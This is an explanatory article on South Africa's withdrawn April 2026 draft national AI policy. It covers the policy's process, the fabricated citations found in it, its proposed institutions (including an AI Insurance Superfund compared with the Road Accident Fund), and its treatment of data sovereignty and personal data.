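# South Africa's withdrawn draft AI policy and its invented references (2026)

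## How South Africa came to publish a draft AI policy in April 2026

On 10 April 2026 the South African government published an 86-page draft national policy on artificial intelligence for public comment. Sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it after the news site News24 reported that at least six of its 67 academic references were to works that did not exist (explain.co.za, 2026). The department then suspended two officials and brought in a panel of outside experts, according to The Citizen. A rewritten version is due before Cabinet by March 2027, and the public will be able to comment only after that, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

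### The department and its minister

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) produced the draft. It is responsible for national policy on telecommunications, broadcasting, the post and the digital economy, but does not run networks. A separate regulator, the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA), licenses the companies that do. In *Communications and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2026/27*, Malatsi said the department's role was to help the digital economy grow "through policy, legislation, and coordination", not to build every tower or lay every fibre line. Policy documents are therefore a large part of what DCDT produces, which helps to explain why a faulty one did it so much damage.

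Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA). In the May 2024 election, the African National Congress (ANC) lost the parliamentary majority it had held since 1994 and formed a coalition with the DA and several smaller parties, called the Government of National Unity. The DA, the second-largest party in the coalition, received six ministries, including communications. Malatsi therefore needed the agreement of a Cabinet in which ANC ministers outnumbered DA ministers, and he answered to a Parliament in which the DA had won 87 of the 400 National Assembly seats.

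### What a draft policy is in South African law

The notice at the head of the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) cites section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution as its authority. Section 85 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) lists the ways in which the President and the Cabinet exercise executive power. Paragraph (b) covers "developing and implementing national policy", while a separate paragraph covers preparing legislation. A policy made under (b) states what the executive intends to do. Parliament does not have to pass it, and it creates no legal duty for a company or a citizen. In *South Africa* (2026), a note to clients on the day of publication, the law firm Bowmans told businesses that the draft was "not binding law".

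Cabinet had approved the draft only for publication and would adopt a final version after public comment. According to the law firm Michalsons, each sector would then write its own strategy, and supporting regulations would follow. A statute on AI would need a bill and a vote in Parliament. The draft could lead to enforceable rules only through these later steps, although explain.co.za called it the country's first real attempt at binding rules on AI. Neither the publication nor the withdrawal changed the law. Kabelo Dlothi, a lawyer quoted in *SA's AI policy moves to comment phase* (Mawson, 2026), listed the general statutes that already apply to AI, including the country's data protection law, the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), and the acts on consumer protection and cybercrime.

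South Africa's standard guide to making policy is the Presidency's *National Policy Development Framework 2020* (2020), which Cabinet approved in December 2020. It describes a traditional sequence: a green paper for discussion, a white paper that states broadly what government will do, and then a bill. According to the framework, departments had come to apply this sequence less rigorously over time. The draft AI policy was called neither a green paper nor a white paper, though it functioned much like a draft white paper. The framework also cites section 195 of the Constitution, which requires the state to encourage the public to take part in policy-making, and a Cabinet resolution that every policy must undergo a socio-economic impact assessment before approval.

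Some of the guide's criticisms of existing practice seem more relevant after the draft AI policy of April 2026. According to the guide, the move from opinion-based to evidence-based policy is slow, and policy development is often "a rushed process" at the expense of quality and consultation.

### From the 2024 framework to the gazette

Officials told Parliament that work on the policy began in 2020, several years before Malatsi's appointment, and that South Africa led the writing of an AI blueprint for the African Union in 2021, as Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed*. A discussion document, the Draft National AI Plan, came out in April 2024. There was also a national government summit that month, which Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) counts as part of the same process. In August 2024, weeks after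 Malatsi took office, DCDT published the National AI Policy Framework (the 2024 framework), a shorter document of principles. The department told Parliament that the framework's drafters had compared the strategies of the Netherlands, Chile, Thailand, Norway and Rwanda, and looked at the European Union's AI Act.

DCDT received 32 submissions on the 2024 framework. According to its explanatory note, the draft policy is based partly on the framework, those submissions and consultations "with government structures through the Cabinet Cluster process". Clusters are standing groups of departments with related work, such as the economic cluster. Ministers and directors-general (the civil servants who head departments) use them to settle differences between departments before a proposal reaches the full Cabinet.

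The draft received its impact-assessment certificate in early February 2026. On 24 February officials told the portfolio committee on communications and digital technologies, the National Assembly committee that oversees DCDT, that all five clusters had agreed to send the policy to Cabinet. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that summarised the briefing, took this to mean broad support across departments and a text "ready for public scrutiny". These steps were weaker evidence of readiness than the firm suggested. The impact assessment, as the Presidency describes it, covers a policy's likely costs, risks and fit with national priorities, and an assessor could judge all of these competently without checking the references.

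Members of the committee were mostly worried about delay. Some asked whether DCDT could finish the policy, regulations and guidelines before its target of 2027/28. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, then the director-general, agreed that the department should review the time frames. Mlindi Mashologu, the deputy director-general for the digital society and economy, said that if the draft appeared in March, DCDT should be able to complete the final policy by the middle of the next financial year. Mzekandaba reports that members also raised concerns about skills, job losses, where data would be stored and how the public would hear of the consultation. The text was not yet public, so members had little opportunity to question its references.

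Cabinet approved the draft for comment on 25 March 2026, in a decision that the gazette notice describes as "combined with" a special sitting on 1 April. Explain.co.za counts two separate approvals, but the wording fits one decision spread over two meetings at least as well. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, announced the approval at a briefing on 2 April, according to SAnews' *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (2026). Malatsi signed the notice on 9 April. It appeared the next day as General Notice 3880 in Government Gazette 54477, the state's official journal, with comments due by 16:00 on 10 June. The draft's title page was still dated March 2026, which may be why Cabinet later gave March as the month of publication in a statement carried by SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

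Omega Shelembe, the acting director-general, signed the foreword, also on 9 April. The department's political head and its most senior official at the time had therefore both put their names to the document, regardless of who compiled its references.

Section 1.4 of the draft describes DCDT's process as "phased, consultative, and evidence-based" and says that it followed the Presidency's 2020 guide. The steps it lists are desktop research, comparison with international practice, a search for gaps in existing policy, and use of the report of the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, an earlier advisory body on new technology. It also mentions consultations with academia, industry, civil society, grassroots movements and government departments, and a "key working group" that studied the effects of AI on health, education, finance, agriculture and public safety. The section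 does not name the group's members or the people who wrote the text, and it does not mention AI tools.

This account is slightly hard to reconcile with the explanatory note a few pages earlier, which mentions no outside contributions except the 32 submissions and says that the final approach "will require extensive external consultations" with experts and interest groups. The two passages are compatible if the earlier consultations were thin, or if they took place before the 2024 framework, but a reader of the draft cannot tell which. In 2025, DCDT's lead on AI policy described the exercise as "an act of acknowledging that we don't know enough", as Schutters (2026) recalled in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations*.

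### What the draft set out

The draft's vision is "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa". It names education, healthcare and agriculture as the critical sectors, and public administration as the means of reaching them. It uses a framework called the Futures Triangle to argue that South Africa needs a policy. The framework sorts the forces acting on a country into the push of the present (fast-moving technology, economic need), the pull of the future (growth, social equity) and the weight of the past (unequal access to technology and education, slow institutions, old regulations). The draft concludes that without a coherent policy South Africa would fall behind and its inequalities could deepen.

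The draft policy groups its proposals under six strategic pillars, each divided into two or three "building blocks", fourteen in all. Early reports differ on the number of pillars. Baker McKenzie listed five after the February briefing, and TechCentral reported fourteen, evidently counting the building blocks.

| Pillar | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Capacity and talent development | AI teaching from school to university; retraining for workers; supercomputers and better connectivity |
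| AI for inclusive growth and job creation | Research centres; funding, tax breaks and supervised test environments for start-ups |
| Responsible governance | Cybersecurity; remedies for deepfakes; data protection in line with POPIA; a code of conduct for AI professionals |
| Ethical and inclusive AI | Local ethical standards; measures against bias |
| Cultural preservation and international integration | Digital records of indigenous languages, music and art; translation across the 12 official languages |
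| Human-centred deployment | Human control over AI systems; explanations of their decisions; use in public services |

To supervise all this the draft proposed a set of new institutions, among them an AI Insurance Superfund for people harmed by AI.

Section 7.3 of the draft adopts a risk-based approach to regulation, in which the state sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and regulates the more dangerous ones more strictly. The draft acknowledges "some inspiration" from the European Union's AI Act, which bans a few uses outright and places heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk. Section 7.3 sets no thresholds between levels of risk, but elsewhere the chapter gives credit scoring, law enforcement and healthcare as examples of high-risk settings. In those settings, developers and users of AI would have to explain a system's outputs in terms people can understand, and people affected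 by an automated decision would get a plain-language notice and a way to challenge it. High-stakes systems would have to be tested for bias.

Much of the rest is deliberately loose. An earlier chapter compares four general approaches (putting ethics first, regulating flexibly and revising often, putting economic growth first, and following international standards), gives the drawbacks of each, and recommends a combination of all four that varies by sector. The explanatory note says phrases like "establish guidelines/standards" were left open so that industry and specialists could help define them. It calls the draft a "work-in-progress" and "a point of departure". That is reasonable for a consultation document, but it leaves commenters with few firm rules to argue over, so the cited evidence makes up more of what they could examine.

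The timetable is firmer, but it was already out of date when it was published. Year 1, 2025/26, was for finalising the policy, publishing draft requirements for AI uses that pose unacceptable risks, and starting on guidelines. In Year 2, 2026/27, DCDT would publish the guidelines and put the requirements for high-risk uses into effect. Draft requirements for medium and low risks, sector strategies, and the design and funding of the new institutions were also scheduled for that year. The remaining work was scheduled for Year 3, 2027/28.

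South Africa's financial year begins on 1 April, so by 10 April Year 1 had been over for ten days. Its main task, a final policy, still required a two-month consultation and another Cabinet decision. The special Cabinet sitting had fallen on the first day of Year 2. Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment*, another law firm's bulletin, told clients that the process had entered Year 2. DCDT knew the real schedule, because Mashologu had told Parliament in February that the department would finalise the policy in 2026/27, but nobody updated the draft. The error is minor compared with the invented references, but it appears on the third page, which suggests that the draft went through its last approvals without a close reading.

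### How a language model produces a false reference

When Malatsi withdrew the draft, he said "the most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations had gone into it without proper checks. A realistic-looking citation that a language model produces for a work that does not exist is usually called a hallucinated reference. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Citations in that text follow a regular pattern of surname, initials, year, title, journal, volume and pages. The citation for a famous work appears so often that the most likely continuation is also the correct one. For instance, the draft's footnotes cite the article "Deep learning" by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton in *Nature* in 2015, with the right volume and pages, and a model could well reproduce that reference from its training alone. On a narrow subject,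 such as the regulation of AI in one African country, no single citation dominates, so the model completes the pattern with probable parts, such as a surname common in the field, a recent year, a title built from the words of the request and a journal that publishes on such topics. Some of these parts may be real even though the combination matches no existing work. Unless the program around the model includes a search, it does not look anything up. Schutters inferred that something of this kind had happened in the draft, where a citation joined a credible scholarly name to a real law journal. A user who asks for a source to support a claim also tends to get a title that supports it, so the false reference can fit the argument better than a real one would.

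Retrieval makes invented references less likely. Software first searches a library catalogue, a database of journal articles or the web, and gives the records it finds to the model, which writes its answer from them. The author, title and page numbers can then come from an actual entry, along with a link or a digital object identifier (a permanent code that publishers assign to an article) that a reader can follow. If the search finds nothing suitable, the model may still fall back on prediction. It may also copy a detail wrongly or cite a real article for a claim that the article does not support. Readers can catch that last error only by reading the source. A work that does not exist is much easier to detect, since anyone can search for its title in the journal that supposedly published it. Stellenbosch University (2026), which cited the draft's withdrawal in its guidance on referencing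 with generative AI, warned in particular against "uncritical and unverified use" of such tools.

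## The institutions the draft proposed, including the AI Insurance Superfund

The new institutions were the most concrete part of a draft that left most of its rules undecided. In section 4.6, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies listed seven bodies it would create "for regulation of AI in South Africa". It described most of them in one or two sentences.

| Body | What it would do | Legal form | Funding |
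|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or National AI Office | Coordinate AI policy and its implementation with government, industry and civil society; monitor progress | Undecided: a Schedule 3 public entity or a more independent non-profit company | Partly public if independent; otherwise not stated |
| AI Ethics Board | "Enforce ethical governance"; consider bias, privacy and fairness; take in the views of companies' own ethics boards | Possibly a non-profit company, with the same choice left open | As for the Commission |
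| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit AI systems, issue certifications, assess effects on gender and human rights | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Ombudsperson Office | Let people challenge AI-driven decisions and receive redress | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people or entities harmed by AI where liability is hard to determine | Not stated | Not stated |
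| National AI Safety Institute | Advance the science of AI safety with similar bodies abroad; write and update guidelines | Not stated | Not stated |
| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Monitor service delivery across government and society to make it more efficient | Not stated | Not stated |

The draft says the relationship between "the Board" and DCDT would determine whether the Ethics Board became a Schedule 3 public entity, a state body whose budget and audits come under the Public Finance Management Act. The Commission's entry contains the same sentence, including the words "the Board", so the drafters seem to have copied it from one entry to the other.

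A non-profit company cannot enforce rules on outsiders unless a statute or contract gives it that authority, and section 4.6 does not propose a statute. The Regulatory Authority would need a legal right to inspect a company's models and data before it could audit them. The "redress" promised through the Ombudsperson could mean overturning a decision, awarding money or just writing to whoever made it. Later in the draft, legislation appears as a way to broaden data protection and as an option for sectors "where it is appropriate", but neither passage mentions the new bodies.

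The draft is just as incomplete on funding. DCDT had put off funding decisions to 2026/27, and the draft's section on resources assigns funds to data centres, start-ups and research grants without mentioning the new bodies. Tech Labari, a technology news site, described this as "Seven Bodies, Zero Budget Lines". According to a parenthesis in section 4.6, the Commission could house some of the other institutions, which would save money. This would be sensible for the Safety Institute but awkward for the Regulatory Authority, which would then audit AI systems from inside the office responsible for getting AI adopted.

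Unlike the other proposed institutions, the Monitoring Centre would use AI rather than regulate it. The draft calls it a "central nerve-centre" for making services more efficient. Chapter 8 separately proposes a mechanism to combine data from different sources into "a complete security and activity view". If the Centre is meant to run that mechanism, it would hold a great deal of information about residents, and section 4.6 sets no limit on what it could collect. This probably deserved more attention than it got. Daily Investor's list of the new institutions leaves the Centre out.

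### Three bodies, seven bodies, and a Council

The number of institutions changes from section to section. The objectives in section 4.2 list three: the Ethics Board, the Commission and the Regulatory Authority. Section 4.6 lists seven. Section 4.7 lists three again, but with an "AI Regulatory Council" in place of the Authority. The draft does not explain what the Council is. It is most likely the Authority under another name, but a council is usually a group of members who meet to coordinate, while an authority has staff, inspectors and powers of its own.

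Section 9.4.2 calls for an "independent oversight body" to certify high-stakes AI applications, which may be an eighth body. The Regulatory Authority already issues certifications under section 4.6. Section 9.6.2 adds the option of licensing high-risk systems, with standards bodies involved. Depending on how DCDT resolved the overlap, a hospital that wanted to use a diagnostic system could face two certifiers and a licensing process, or one agency doing all three jobs.

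The draft similarly spreads responsibility for compliance across several bodies. Section 4.5 has DCDT "oversee AI regulatory compliance". Section 4.6 assigns monitoring and audits to the Authority, while section 7.1 assigns them to the Authority and the Ethics Board jointly. The draft also calls both the Commission and the Monitoring Centre a "nerve-centre".

DCDT's defence of open-ended wording does not explain why the draft used two names for one regulator. The drafters most likely combined passages from different stages of the work without settling on one design. This made it harder for people to prepare comments, because an objection to the Authority might not apply to the Council.

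### ICASA, the other regulators and the Regulatory Forum

South Africa already has regulators whose work touches AI, and section 4.7 would keep them. The biggest change is for ICASA, the communications regulator. TechCentral noted that the draft would expand ICASA's mandate to the ethical use of AI in telecommunications, information technology and broadcasting. In practice, ICASA would check for unfair or discriminatory results when companies use AI to recommend content, manage networks or target advertising. It would require algorithmic impact assessments (studies of how an automated system is likely to affect people) for high-risk systems its licensees use. It would also help write technical standards for AI in new networks, run supervised test environments and learn to audit algorithms.

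Only companies with an ICASA licence would have to carry out impact assessments. Social networks and international streaming services generally do not have one, although recommendation systems matter at least as much to them as to licensed broadcasters.

The other regulators would stay closer to their present work:

- The Information Regulator, which enforces POPIA, would oversee personal data in AI systems. Section 9.3.1 would also strengthen its work against misinformation and disinformation, a very different job from data protection.
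- The Competition Commission would look after fairness in digital markets.
- The financial regulators would cover AI in financial technology. They are the South African Reserve Bank and the Financial Sector Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial firms treat customers.
- The South African Human Rights Commission would monitor AI for compliance with human rights law and address bias, which overlaps with the assessments planned for the Regulatory Authority.

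DCDT would run a National AI Regulatory Forum to coordinate "oversight, standards, and ethical guidance". Its members would be ICASA, the Information Regulator, the Competition Commission, the two financial regulators, the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (a state research body) and the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition. The draft mentions joint compliance protocols, shared audit infrastructure and task teams, but it does not give the Forum power to settle disputes between regulators.

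The Forum's membership does not include the AI Regulatory Authority or the Human Rights Commission. It also omits the National Credit Regulator, which supervises lenders, even though credit scoring is one of the draft's standard examples of high-risk AI. The Authority's absence suggests that the draft contains two designs, one in which each existing regulator handles AI in its own sector and the Forum keeps them consistent, and another in which a new Authority audits and certifies AI across the whole economy. Either could work, and a country could combine them if the law established which regulator prevails. Without such a rule, a mobile operator that used AI to decide who could buy a handset on credit might answer to ICASA, the Information Regulator and the Authority for the same decision.

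Section 192 of the Constitution requires an independent authority to regulate broadcasting, and ICASA is that authority. Because a minister's department would coordinate the Forum, the Forum would need clear limits to keep it from steering ICASA's decisions on broadcasters.

Lawyers noticed the crowding quickly. The lawyer Ahmore Burger-Smidt told Daily Investor that the new bodies "could create fragmentation in an already complex regulatory landscape". An analysis carried by Polity, *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026), called the institutional design ambitious, "perhaps overly so". There is a reasonable case on the other side. Sector regulators leave gaps, for instance in hiring software, and few of them can afford their own specialists in auditing AI. A single technical agency that advised all of them would address both problems. DCDT did not make that argument in the draft, and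 it would justify one new body more easily than seven. Others doubted that the state could staff any of them: Kaveer Beharee, the founder of Ubiquity AI, called policy without resourced enforcement "theatre", as quoted by Schutters (2026), in *Can ubuntu principles reshape South Africa's AI governance landscape?*

### How the Road Accident Fund works

The Superfund attracted the most attention of the seven institutions. The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* called the idea "unheard of" and said it could make South Africa a global pioneer or a cautionary tale. The draft describes the fund in two sentences, which appear twice, and mentions it more briefly elsewhere. The fund would be modelled on the Road Accident Fund and act as a "safety net" where liability is difficult to determine. The draft gives so little detail that most of it has to be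 inferred from the Road Accident Fund.

Everyone who buys petrol or diesel in South Africa pays a levy to the Road Accident Fund. The 2026 Budget raised the levy by 7 cents to R2.25 a litre, according to BusinessTech's *Bad news for drivers in South Africa* (2026), so a driver filling a 50-litre tank contributes R112.50. Tax receipts made up 99.4% of the Fund's income in 2025/26, as National Treasury's *Public Entities Quarterly Reporting* shows.

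In return, the Fund takes over drivers' liability. The Supreme Court of Appeal explained in a judgment published by SAFLII, a free online law library, that the Fund compensates people for loss from injury or death on the road, but only where a driver or owner was negligent or acted unlawfully. The claimant has to prove this. The court said judges should read the Act as widely as possible in favour of victims, while guarding public money against illegitimate claims.

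Victims in turn lose most of their right to sue. Section 21 of the Act, reproduced in acts.co.za's *Road Accident Fund Act, 1996 (Act No. 56 of 1996)* (1996), bars claims for injury or death against the driver, the vehicle's owner and the driver's employer. It makes exceptions for cases where the Fund cannot pay and for emotional shock suffered by someone who witnessed or learned of the injury or death. The bar took effect on 1 August 2008, according to LawLibrary's *Road Accident Fund Act, 1996* (1996), whose list of amendments also records a limit on claims for lost income and support. Other sections, listed by acts.co.za, exclude some claims altogether and give the Fund a right of recourse, which sometimes lets it recover what it has paid from someone else.

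The Fund's finances are poor. In 2025/26 it received R46.8 billion and spent R47.9 billion, a deficit that National Treasury put at R1.2 billion after rounding. The budget had assumed a surplus of R0.9 billion. Daily Investor's *State-owned fund that owes South Africans R40 billion is technically insolvent* reported a larger deficit, R2.32 billion, for the year before. However, the annual deficit is a poor measure of the Fund's finances because the Fund can make claimants wait for payment.

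The payment queue is a better measure. On 30 June 2026 the Fund had 301,203 open claims and R22.18 billion in payments that claimants had requested but not received, according to Moonstone's *RAF pays R8.9bn in quarter, but payment queue grows* (2026). The unpaid amount had been R18.56 billion three months earlier. It grew even though the Fund paid out 54% more than in the same quarter of 2025, because the Fund received R12.57 billion in new payment requests. Of the roughly R8.9 billion it paid, R2.02 billion was for claimants' legal costs, more than four times the R436 million for past and future medical expenses.

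Parliament's press release *Liquidity Challenges Facing the Road Accident Fund Concern the Portfolio Committee* (allAfrica, 2026) puts the Fund's payments at R25 billion a month. That cannot be right, because the Fund spent R47.9 billion in a whole year. The figure probably refers to the queue of unpaid claims.

Estimates of what the Fund will eventually owe are much larger. The Organisation Undoing Tax Abuse (OUTA), a campaign group, cited long-term provisions of R387.4 billion, more than eight years of levy income, in *Budget 2026 cushions taxpayers before the polls* (2026). Daily Investor estimated unpaid claims at about R40 billion. Much of the gap comes from a dispute over accounting, because for several years the Fund used a standard that kept most expected claims off its books. Its board has decided to return to the standard used across government and has dropped a court case against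 the Auditor-General, allAfrica reports. The Fund's audit results had worsened since a clean audit in 2019/20, according to the Parliament of South Africa (2026), whose public accounts committee investigated the Fund for ten weeks.

The state had rejected the fault-based model long before DCDT chose it for AI. The South African government's *Road Accident Benefit Scheme Bill* (2017) said in its preamble that the existing system was "not effectively achieving the purpose for which it was created". It proposed defined benefits for road accident victims without proof of fault. The bill never became law, but in October 2026 the transport minister, Barbara Creecy, told Parliament that the focus was on a no-fault system, because establishing who was responsible led to costly litigation. She also wanted to rely less on the fuel levy as electric vehicles spread.

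The Road Accident Fund is difficult to compare with the Superfund because it requires claimants to prove that a driver was at fault, while the Superfund is meant for cases in which fault is hard to establish. If the Superfund used the same test, it would turn away the people it was designed for. Dropping the test would mean writing new rules on the central question of who qualifies for payment. The closest match is a hit-and-run accident, where the Fund can pay even though nobody knows who the driver was, but the victim must still show that the driver was negligent.

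### A hypothetical claim

In a hypothetical case, Naledi, who runs a small shop, applies to her bank for R60,000 to buy a freezer. Software scores the application, and the bank refuses it automatically. A data supplier has confused her record with that of someone who defaulted on a store account. Naledi borrows from another lender and pays R9,000 more in interest. The bank says that it relied on the developer's score. The developer says that the model worked properly on bad data, and the supplier says that it instructed customers in its terms to verify each match.

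The bank would owe Naledi the notice, explanation and way to challenge the decision that the draft promises to people affected by automated decisions. POPIA already provides some of this. Section 71 restricts decisions made solely by automated profiling, including profiling of creditworthiness, and the draft calls that section a useful tool for transparency. Naledi could also take the refusal to the proposed Ombudsperson.

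Suppose the bank corrects the record but will not pay the R9,000, so Naledi applies to the Superfund. The draft leaves at least six points open.

1. Who decides that liability is unclear, and when. Three firms blaming each other is an ordinary dispute, and courts settle such disputes regularly. Section 99 of POPIA allows a claim for damages against the organisation responsible for processing someone's data, even without intent or negligence. The Superfund could tell Naledi to sue the bank. If she had to lose in court before it would help her, it would not have spared her the expense. Section 7.1 of the draft also requires every institution using AI to name an accountable official or entity. If accountable there means legally liable, her case is not ambiguous at all.

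2. What Naledi must prove. The draft refers to people "harmed by AI-driven outcomes". She might need to show an error, negligence by one of the firms, or only that an AI system refused her. The last test would admit every rejected applicant, including those whom the bank refused for good reason. A stricter test would require evidence that the bank would have approved the loan on correct data, and the firms hold that evidence. Public audits, which the draft proposes, might reveal a general fault without showing what happened to one application.

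3. Which losses count, and up to what amount. The Road Accident Fund covers injury and death, while Naledi has lost only money. Section 4.6 would compensate "individuals or entities", so a company could presumably claim lost profits, but section 7.3 mentions only individuals. There is no cap and no minimum. One claim for R9,000 might cost more to process than to pay, and if the same fault affected 50,000 applicants the total would be R450 million.

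4. Who pays in. The candidates include banks, developers, data suppliers, everyone who uses AI, and taxpayers. Fuel is a convenient thing to tax because people who drive more buy more of it and also create more risk. AI has no obvious equivalent. A charge on revenue would fall on harmless uses as well, a charge per decision would require firms to count and report their decisions, and a foreign developer might be hard to charge at all. DCDT could not impose a levy by policy in any case. That takes an act of Parliament, and only the finance minister may introduce the bill.

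5. Whether Naledi could still sue. The phrase "safety net" suggests that she could. Following the Road Accident Fund would suggest the opposite, and she would then depend on the Superfund's solvency.

6. Whether the Superfund could recover the money from whoever was at fault. If not, careless firms would pay no more than careful ones. If it could, somebody would still have to work out which firm caused the error.

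### The arguments over the Superfund

The best argument for the Superfund is that Naledi could be paid before anyone works out who was responsible, and she would not have to work it out herself. A fund with lawyers, technical staff and access to audits could compensate her quickly and then pursue the bank, the developer or the supplier. It could also combine thousands of similar cases that would be too small to bring one at a time. People who could never afford an expert witness would benefit most. In comments published in Business Report (2026), two experts, Thaldar and Pillay, called the Superfund a significant step but listed it among four parts of the draft that needed "substantive improvements".

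Much of the opposition rested on the Road Accident Fund's reputation. The activist blog Medialternatives, in *South Africa's Bold New AI Policy*, asked whether the whole policy was a "taxpayer-funded time bomb". The older fund's reputation is a fairly weak objection on its own, since a new fund could have better managers. The design is a bigger worry, because a fund that promises compensation, requires a contest over fault and collects a levy unrelated to its future claims will tend to build up legal bills and a backlog of claims. OUTA argues similarly that raising the Road Accident Fund's levy without fixing the fund's structural failures only moves the burden to motorists.

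The fund would also have an incentive problem that is less serious in the road model. A company can obscure who is at fault for harm from an AI system by keeping poor records or by writing contracts in which each supplier disclaims responsibility, while a driver cannot easily obscure fault for an accident. If a common fund pays when fault is unclear, firms have less reason to keep records that would establish it. A right of recourse would reduce this problem, as would higher contributions from firms that failed to keep adequate logs.

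Other countries have no-fault schemes that address some of the questions in Naledi's case. New Zealand has compensated accidental injuries without proof of fault since 1974, using levies and taxes, and in exchange bars most lawsuits for compensation. The United States has a narrower scheme for vaccine injuries, created by a 1986 law. A small tax on each dose pays for it, and an official table lists the injuries that the scheme presumes the vaccine caused. Claimants must apply to the scheme first but can reject its decision and sue. This is probably a better model for AI than the Road Accident Fund, because the levy falls on the product that creates the risk and the presumption directly addresses the difficulty of proof. But it works because doctors can describe a limited set of injuries in advance, and nobody has a comparable table for the harms of AI.

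Changing liability rules could achieve some of the same results without a fund. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Its manufacturer can be liable without negligence, and a court may presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. South Africa's Consumer Protection Act already makes producers, importers, distributors and retailers jointly liable for harm from defective goods, so an injured consumer can claim the full amount from any one of them. The Act's definition of goods includes software.

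Neither law would help Naledi much, because both cover financial loss only if it follows from injury or damage to property or, under the European law, to data. The simplest rule for her would make the bank pay first and then recover the money from its suppliers under their contracts. The bank chose the system, knows its suppliers and has the money. A fund would still be useful where the responsible firm was bankrupt, out of reach abroad or impossible to identify. A fund limited to those cases would have a much smaller role than the one the draft described and would cost much less to finance.

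## What the draft said about dependence on American and Chinese technology

If AI harms a South African, many of the firms they might need to pursue are abroad. South African organisations rely heavily on American cloud companies and American chips. Huawei, a Chinese company, helped build the country's fibre network and sells a cheaper alternative. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies addressed this dependence mainly in the draft's section on digital infrastructure (9.1.2), where it gave two conflicting pieces of advice.

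### Partnership and the "contrary view"

The item on supercomputing starts by recommending that South Africa invest in infrastructure that uses global cloud services, work with international cloud providers and regional supercomputing hubs, and use capacity offshore. The draft's reason is that AI data centres use a great deal of electricity, and running the work abroad would "reduce the strain on local infrastructure".

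In an indented point underneath, which begins "A contrary view", the draft presents the view that foreign infrastructure endangers sensitive South African data, so the country needs its own infrastructure and measures to protect its data sovereignty (its ability to keep data about its people under its own law and control). The point ends with a call for plans to reduce hardware dependence on the United States and China, given their rivalry.

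DCDT did not choose between these positions. It came closest in the introduction to the section, which calls domestic investment "also needed". Doing both would work if someone decided which data and computing jobs went where. Hospital records could stay on servers under South African control, for example, while a university trained a weather model on rented machines in Ireland. The draft does not divide them this way, nor does it label the choice an "OPTION", as it does with some other unsettled questions. A later item in the same list proposes favourable energy terms for local data centres, which would attract the demand that the offshore plan was meant to avoid.

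It is also unclear where the contrary view ends. The sentence on American and Chinese hardware is worded as an instruction, like the draft's firm proposals, so a reader could take it as DCDT's own position. TechCentral read the whole passage that way in its report of 15 April, which quoted it without the words "A contrary view is that" and left out the recommendation to use foreign clouds. The headline said the draft called South Africa "too dependent" on the two countries, a phrase DCDT never used.

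### What DCDT proposed to do

The concrete measures are scattered over several chapters:

- National data centres joined by a computing network, and affordable supercomputing with priority for education and innovation.
- Regional "AI factories" to keep data under local control, and "giga-factories" that start-ups and researchers would share. DCDT defined neither term.
- Federated African cloud and data platforms. In a federated system, each country would normally keep its own servers and let the others use them under common rules.
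- Protection of citizens' data when the government buys from outside suppliers.
- Protocols for moving data across borders in finance, e-commerce, logistics and health care, under the existing National Policy on Data and Cloud. DCDT wanted to avoid repeating "colonial-era data extraction practices", but it also wanted the protocols to support African free trade, which needs data to move easily.
- Local accountability standards for foreign AI providers. A related passage on "Data Justice" would hold multinationals to specific rules on rights violations and secure fair pay for the South Africans who work for them.
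- Investment in African datasets, research on models for underserved African languages, and easier access for developers to the public broadcasters' content.
- The favourable energy terms, along with steps to secure water and critical minerals.

Most of these would change where data is or which rules apply to it. The draft contains little on hardware beyond a promise of plans and a brief mention of local manufacturing. A plan to buy less from two particular countries would also be hard to reconcile with section 9.2.1, in which DCDT committed not to prescribe "specific technologies or service providers".

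### Personal data as a "public good"

In section 9.2.2, on start-ups, DCDT wrote that the country must treat non-private, unregulated data as a public good, a common argument for open data. In the next sentence, DCDT strangely extended the idea to "local personal data", on the grounds that it provides market intelligence and other advantages.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. POPIA exists largely to restrict who can use personal information. An organisation must collect it for a specific purpose, take no more than it needs, and generally not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. Elsewhere in the draft, DCDT demands strict enforcement of the Act's conditions.

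Suppose a clinic records patients' blood sugar to treat their diabetes, and a start-up wants 10,000 of those records to train a diagnostic tool. If the records are a public good, the clinic should presumably share them. But POPIA gives health information extra protection, so the clinic would need consent or another legal ground. The Act is more lenient towards research, but a commercial product might not qualify as research. The clinic could instead remove everything that identifies a patient, because POPIA does not cover information that nobody can link back to a person. With detailed medical histories, it is difficult to guarantee that nobody can.

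The drafters may have had anonymous data in mind. They may have meant that personal data is a national resource that foreign companies should not take for free, or they may have written "personal" where they meant "non-personal". These readings would lead to quite different laws. DCDT proposed compensation for public institutions that contribute data, but none for the people the data describes.

Ahmore Burger-Smidt, the lawyer whose analysis Polity carried, objected that DCDT had endorsed collecting as little data as possible while calling for a national effort to build large datasets, without explaining how to do both. Burger-Smidt quoted only the draft's sentence on non-private data, but the objection applies more strongly to the sentence after it.

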